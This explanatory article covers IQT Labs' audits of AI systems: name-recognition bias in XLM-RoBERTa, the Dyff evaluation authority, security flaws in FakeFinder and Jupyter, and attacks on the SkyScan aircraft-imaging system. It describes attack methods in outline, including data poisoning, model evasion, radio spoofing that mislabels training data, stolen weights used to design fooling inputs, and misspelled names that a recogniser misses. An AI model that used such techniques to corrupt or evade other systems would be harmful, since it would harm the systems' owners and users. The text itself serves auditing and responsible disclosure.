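Language models split words into subwords, which are often about a syllable long. Calix and Ben-Joseph guessed that XLM-RoBERTa recognised names partly by familiar subwords, and that Saisiyat names contained subwords rare or absent in its training data. Their example is a colon followed by a vertical bar and an apostrophe. The model didn't fail on Amis, another language of Taiwan, which fits the idea that spelling mattered more than the size of the language.

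To test the guess, they added the three characters to the end of names from the other languages, and recall fell for all of them. When they instead added "son", a common ending in English surnames, so that Sofía became Sofíason, recall rose. IQT Labs took this to mean that the model was recognising "namey" groups of letters rather than using the rest of the sentence to identify names.

The experiment shows that endings matter, but it is weaker evidence about Saisiyat because the string is all punctuation. Almost any odd punctuation in the middle of a sentence might confuse a model. Repeating the test with other meaningless strings would help separate the two explanations.

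Calix and Ben-Joseph suggest that adding "son" to names could reduce bias, for example when a college uses a model to rank applicants. That could work where the college already knows the applicant's name. It wouldn't help the analyst with the pile of documents, who would have to find the names first.

The auditors also tested RoBERTa's output for bias. They had a related model, RoBERTa Base, fill in the blank in sentences of the form "[name] is carefully holding a ___", then used a second model to score the sentiment of each result from −1 (most negative) to 1. With ordinary names, the score was negative for only a few languages, including Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic. With the three characters added, it was negative for almost every language except Indonesian. IQT Labs listed RoBERTa's tendency to assign negative sentiment to rare names among the audit's main concerns.

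That conclusion seems too strong. The second model scored the whole sentence, including the name, and Calix and Ben-Joseph note that "Satan is carefully holding a baby" scores very badly. A colon followed by a vertical bar also looks like an emoticon of an unimpressed face, and a sentiment model might well score it as one. Scoring the same sentences with the object held fixed would show how much of the change came from RoBERTa.

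The team turned these tests into an open-source scanner called Daisy Bell, after the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Anyone can install it and scan models from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, for bias in recognising names, filling in blanks and sorting text into categories.

A scanner makes it easy to add languages, but auditors still have to decide how many to test. Testing all 7,000 would be excessive, and an auditor who knows how the system will be used can choose languages based on the names likely to appear in its documents. If unusual spelling causes the failures, as the subword idea suggests, auditors can also test unusual spellings directly, without finding a language for each.

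Bias can also enter before anyone trains a model. In the SkyScan audit, IQT Labs considered how skewed collection of aircraft photographs might affect a classifier trained on them. For example, SkyScan's labelled images would not include aircraft that broadcast no signal, and those may be the aircraft an intelligence agency most wants to recognise.

### From one audit to many

IQT Labs and the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organisation UL Research Institutes, proposed an "evaluation authority" that would reuse tests so that auditors didn't have to start every audit from scratch. This trusted body would keep test data secret, run the same tests on many AI systems and publish only summary results. They modelled it on Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894. IQT Labs argued that people must still identify the risks, but that once they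 have written a test, running it again costs almost nothing.

The data have to stay secret because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If developers had the list of names, they could train a model on it, and the model's score would improve even if it still missed other names. Chadda and colleagues therefore distinguish an evaluation authority from a benchmark, which developers use to improve their systems.

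They acknowledge that if the test is kept secret, a developer who sees only summary scores may not learn exactly what went wrong. FakeFinder's auditors had already faced this problem with Facebook's undisclosed test videos, so even a summary needs some detail about what the test covers. The names test is also only partly secret, since Daisy Bell had already made a very similar test public.

The software has three layers. In the developer layer, a model's owner uploads the model or picks one from Hugging Face. In the auditor layer, auditors write tests, pair each with a protected dataset and run them. The reporting layer turns the results into a dated report, so readers can compare a later version of the model with an earlier one.

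For their demonstration, Chadda and colleagues ran the names test on versions of XLM-RoBERTa, BERT and the French model CamemBERT that developers had already adapted to recognise names. They presented the results side by side to help readers choose a model for particular languages. To show that the system wasn't limited to text, they also tested six sizes of an image classifier called ResNet on blurred and otherwise damaged pictures, for an imagined buyer who wanted the smallest model that was robust enough.

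They link the names test to three real moderation failures on Facebook, including one in which Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili propaganda for the terrorist group al-Shabaab went unflagged. They admit this link is speculative, because only Meta knows how its software works. The link is also loose, because the test covers people's names, while the failures involved news outlets, a landmark and an organisation. Their advice for new incidents is more convincing. They recommend collecting the posts that the system should have flagged, making them into a protected test, and running every later version of the system against it.

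The authority sets no pass mark. Chadda and colleagues say any threshold for "good enough" is hard to defend for most such tests, and they hope that comparisons will push companies to compete on safety. That avoids the trouble with the four-fifths rule, but it fits badly with their other aim, for the authority to act as a "release gate" for models, which requires a rule for deciding which models pass. Comparison alone also can't protect anyone if every model on the list is poor. A buyer or regulator who knows how a model will be used would have to set the minimum.

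### Dyff in 2025 and 2026

The software, called Dyff, is still in development. The *Dyff* entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI describes it as a free, open-source platform that runs AI systems inside the tester's own infrastructure, so the test data never leave it. Dyff stores each system under a permanent identifier, which lets testers reproduce an evaluation later.

The Digital Safety Research Institute has used it for a contest in detecting edited images. According to the institute's guide for entrants, *Example Submission for the SAFE*, submissions run without internet access and must sort each image into one of four classes: natural, fully synthetic, partly synthetic, or edited by other means such as copying and pasting. A team from Milan won every task, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge*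 (2026).

Dyff's developers released new versions of its client software every few weeks in late 2025 and early 2026, and piwheels' *dyff-client* lists version 0.25.0 for 27 March 2026. But Dyff is still some way from being the AI equivalent of a product safety mark. UL Research Institutes warns in its *dyff package* that nobody should use the software unless they are actively collaborating on the research project behind it.

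## Testing the security of the whole system

The IC framework's section on testing includes a question about whether anyone tested an AI "for potential security threats in any/all levels of its stack" and dealt with the risks. A stack is everything an AI system needs to work: the hardware, servers, libraries of ready-made code, model and interface. The U.S. Intelligence Community gives three levels as examples (software, AI framework and model) but no method for testing any of them. The phrase "any/all" would also let an agency answer yes after testing only one level.

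IQT Labs tried to examine the whole system. Brennen argues that attackers often take the easiest way in, and that where an organisation hosts a model and how people access it can matter more than the model itself. She thinks discussions of AI security focus too much on clever ways to fool models. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Lohn, Khan and colleagues describe a famous example, a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern made an image-recognition algorithm misidentify it. Attackers design such patterns by analysing the numbers inside a neural network, which takes considerable expertise.

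Brennen's argument is plausible, but the easiest attack depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants an agency's files will look for a weak server, but one who only wants a fake video to pass as real doesn't have to break into anything and might get past FakeFinder just by using a technique other than face swap.

### FakeFinder, from the map to the code

The auditors began with a diagram of the system. Running FakeFinder required at least eight virtual servers on Amazon's cloud, a storage area, a shared file system and a registry that held packaged copies of the detector models. Brennen and Ashley point out that they had to consider these parts in combination as well as individually. Eleven components make 55 possible pairs, although not every pair communicates.

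They then listed every software library by name and version and looked up its known flaws in public sources such as the CVE database, which gives each reported flaw a number. They checked whether an attacker could exploit each flaw in FakeFinder, since a flaw in library code that the program never uses may do no harm. This step can only find flaws that somebody has already reported.

The auditors didn't have time to list every way the cloud services could be set up wrongly, so they concentrated on the set-up that FakeFinder's documentation recommends. The documentation tells users to give the detector servers permission only to read stored files. But a user who isn't allowed to create such a restricted account might let the system use their own, which could have much broader permissions. An intruder could then tamper with the detectors' weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's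 predictions, without knowing how to fool a model.

The auditors also considered fuzzing, in which testers feed a program a huge variety of normal and abnormal inputs to see whether any makes it misbehave. They dropped the idea because few tools existed for generating unusual video frames, and they had no time to build one. This left a significant gap, because FakeFinder is meant to open suspicious videos from unknown sources, and fuzzing is a good way to check whether a malformed file can do damage.

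Finally, Ashley read through the code by hand, which was slow but revealed the system's worst flaw. FakeFinder did not properly check uploaded files or control where it saved them, so an outsider without a password could replace parts of the program and take over. The intruder could then watch other users' videos, steal credentials, start new servers at the owner's expense or corrupt the stored detectors. For an intelligence agency, even a list of the videos its analysts had checked could be sensitive.

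An agency might not notice the intrusion. A crude attack would be obvious because it would stop FakeFinder from working, but a subtler one could take place mostly inside a single cloud account. Brennen and Ashley's early work suggested that monitoring traffic in and out of the system might not be enough to detect it.

The auditors found a second serious flaw in a debugging tool that the developers had left switched on, and used it to reach the detector models and their weights. An attacker who stole a secret model's weights could use them to design inputs that fool it, so an ordinary software fault can make a model easier to attack. The exposure mattered less here because FakeFinder's detectors were already public.

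Brennen and Ashley recommended switching off debugging before sharing code, making file systems read-only where possible and encrypting traffic between the servers. They also wanted the developers to rewrite the faulty upload functions, warn affected users and automate the set-up so that fewer people would make configuration mistakes.

One of the audit's three main findings was that FakeFinder was a prototype and not ready for production. Brennen and Ashley don't blame the developers for this, since people build prototypes to find out what is possible. They say that established software practices could have fixed the flaws, but that data scientists may not follow those practices when they build a prototype. Someone who finds a working tool on the internet may assume it is more mature than it is. A clear notice would help with this, as it would with the face-swap problem, but it would not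 keep intruders out.

### The hidden files in Jupyter

Ashley had no complete tool built on RoBERTa to attack, so he tested Jupyter Notebook, the program he assumed people would use to reach the model. Millions of people use it to write and run code in a web browser. Each time someone starts it, it sets up a small server on the computer and gives that server access to the files in a chosen folder.

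Ashley planned only to repeat a known attack from 2021, to show the danger of using an old version. He began on 25 April 2022. The attack let him read sensitive files but, unexpectedly, not change them. He found that he could change them if he included an access token, a random password that Jupyter generates when it starts, so he looked at how well Jupyter protected the token.

The token was in a hidden file. Jupyter left hidden files out of its lists but still returned one if a request gave the file's name, and some names were easy to guess. Within about three days of the discovery, Ashley had combined this flaw with the older attack and broken into a test system. He later realised that he had been running the older attack incorrectly. IQT Labs quotes him as saying that if he had done it properly, "I never would've noticed this."

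IQT Labs already had a procedure for such cases. Ashley and a colleague, Charlie Lewis, had sketched it out the year before, when they found a more critical flaw in another tool during a project on 5G networks. It has five steps:

1. Confirm the flaw and, if useful, build a demonstration.
2. Contact the software's developers.
3. Request a CVE number.
4. Develop a repair, if the team wants to.
5. Say nothing in public for 60 to 90 days, so that the developers have time to release a repair.

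Ashley spent a week on the first step before he contacted Jupyter's developers, who confirmed the problem and found that a related program, Jupyter Server, shared it. He then traced the cause through the source code and wrote a fix himself with their feedback. The fix added the missing check to individual files, so Jupyter now returns an error when someone asks for a hidden one. The whole process took seven weeks.

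IQT Labs considers the embargo the most important step. The lab had been less careful with its own tool, FakeFinder. Brennen and Ashley described its upload flaw in detail while they were still working with the developers to fix it. The prototype probably had few users, but anyone could install it.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published an advisory for each Jupyter program on 14 June 2022.

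| | Jupyter Notebook | Jupyter Server |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2022-29238 | CVE-2022-29241 |
| Possible harm | A logged-in user could reach hidden files | An attacker could steal the access token and possibly take control of the system |
| Severity, out of 10 | 4.3 (medium) | 8.8 (high) |
| Repaired in version | 6.4.12 | 1.17.1 |

The severity scores come from OSV's *GHSA-v7vq-3x77-87vg* (2022) and OSV's *CVE-2022-29241* (2022), entries in a database of flaws in open-source software. The scores differ because the advisories describe different dangers. NVD's *CVE-2022-29238* (2022) rates the Notebook flaw as having relatively low impact, because anyone who could exploit it was already logged in and could usually open the same files by other means. In the Server case, according to NVD's *CVE-2022-29241*, an outsider who had compromised a user's browser could use that person's session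 to obtain the token, but only if the user had started the server in a folder that contained their home directory. The claim that a flaw might affect millions therefore needs qualifying, and IQT Labs acknowledges that many users would not have been exposed.

The discovery was useful to many people, but it reveals little about RoBERTa, because the same flaw would threaten any model or other file opened through Jupyter. IQT Labs accepts that this was not a comprehensive security analysis. Its case for counting Jupyter as part of the AI stack is stronger. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Notebook flaw as a supply-chain weakness in AI tooling because so many people use the program to develop AI.

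### SkyScan and its radio signals

SkyScan's stack includes an outdoor camera and radio receiver. Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and altitude in ADS-B signals, which anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up. SkyScan selects an aircraft, points the camera at its reported position, takes a photograph and labels it with the broadcast identity. In meadej's *SkyScan*, a copy of the original project, the developers then use Jupyter notebooks to prepare the images and train models on them.

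SkyScan's hardware exposes it to more kinds of attack than FakeFinder faced. Attackers had to reach FakeFinder's servers over a network, but someone could interfere with SkyScan by transmitting a radio signal or walking up to the tripod. ADS-B has no built-in way to verify who sent a message, so SkyScan could record a false one even if its computer were perfectly secure.

IQT Labs sorted the hardware risks as technical, mechanical or architectural. It didn't define these categories in its announcement, but the system's design suggests examples. A forged radio signal might be a technical risk. A knock to the tripod might be a mechanical one, since the camera has to be level and correctly aligned to track accurately. The way the modules exchange messages might be an architectural risk. According to the project page for *SkyScan*, IQT Labs' updated version of the system, the component that passes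 these messages has no security features enabled and is not meant for production.

To judge how serious the risks were, the auditors designed and carried out ten attacks. The five that IQT Labs names are:

- **GPS spoofing**, which uses false satellite signals to make a receiver calculate the wrong position.
- **ADS-B spoofing**, which uses false aircraft broadcasts.
- **Data poisoning**, which corrupts the examples that a model learns from.
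- **Model evasion**, which alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it.
- **"Model-in-the-Middle"**, which IQT Labs describes as a data-science twist on the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly intercepts and perhaps changes messages between two parties. The name suggests that the attacker inserts a model at some point in the process.

These attacks can overlap, because a false radio signal can also poison the training data. If a signal shifts the reported position of an aircraft 10 km away sideways by 1 km, the camera will point almost six degrees off target. If the camera has zoomed in to a view two degrees wide, it will photograph empty sky, but whoever prepares the data can easily find and delete such pictures. A signal with the right position and the wrong identity would do more damage, because SkyScan would take a good photograph of one aircraft and label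 it as another. The error might go unnoticed until a model had learned from it.

Spoofing could affect SkyScan even if the attacker isn't targeting it. FrontierSI's *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation Using ADS-B Data* (2026) reports that false satellite-navigation signals now affect thousands of flights a day. In one case it describes, spoofing thousands of kilometres away made aircraft falsely appear in Australian airspace. In the updated SkyScan, the operator types in the camera's position, so false GPS signals shouldn't change it. But the system still relies on the positions that aircraft report. One sensible defence would be to check each label against the photograph, or against a second receiver elsewhere, before training a model on it.

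Two team members worked together on the attacks that combined hardware and software, including GPS spoofing. Brennen says this was possible only because one of them had significant hardware expertise.

### What a clean result would mean

The audit teams were small but found serious faults quickly. Most were ordinary software faults that a good security engineer could have found without knowing much about AI. This is a strong reason to include ordinary security work in an AI audit, because leaked files harm users just as much when the model is sound.

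This is weaker evidence that the model is seldom an attacker's easiest way into a system. The flaws Ashley found were in software, which is his field as a software engineer. In their account of FakeFinder's security review, he and Brennen describe no attempt to fool the detectors with specially altered videos, although the IC framework also asks about such attacks. When IQT Labs' data scientists examined RoBERTa, they found a weakness in the model itself. It misses names with certain endings, which an attacker could exploit just by choosing how to write a name.

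Brennen and Ashley say their review of FakeFinder was "by no means" exhaustive. That limitation matters most when a review finds nothing. If 80 of every 100 prototypes had a serious flaw, and a review like this one detected it half the time, the review would miss 40 flawed prototypes and correctly pass the 20 sound ones. Two-thirds of the 60 that passed would therefore have a serious flaw. A second reviewer, equally good and working independently, would catch another 20 flawed prototypes, but half of the 40 that passed both reviews would still have a serious flaw.

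Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose one finds six flaws, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. The first reviewer has found three of the second's five flaws, or 60%. If the first reviewer's six flaws are also about 60% of the total, there are about ten in all. The reviewers have found eight between them, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for both reviewers to see, as they might be if two software engineers reviewed SkyScan's radio equipment.
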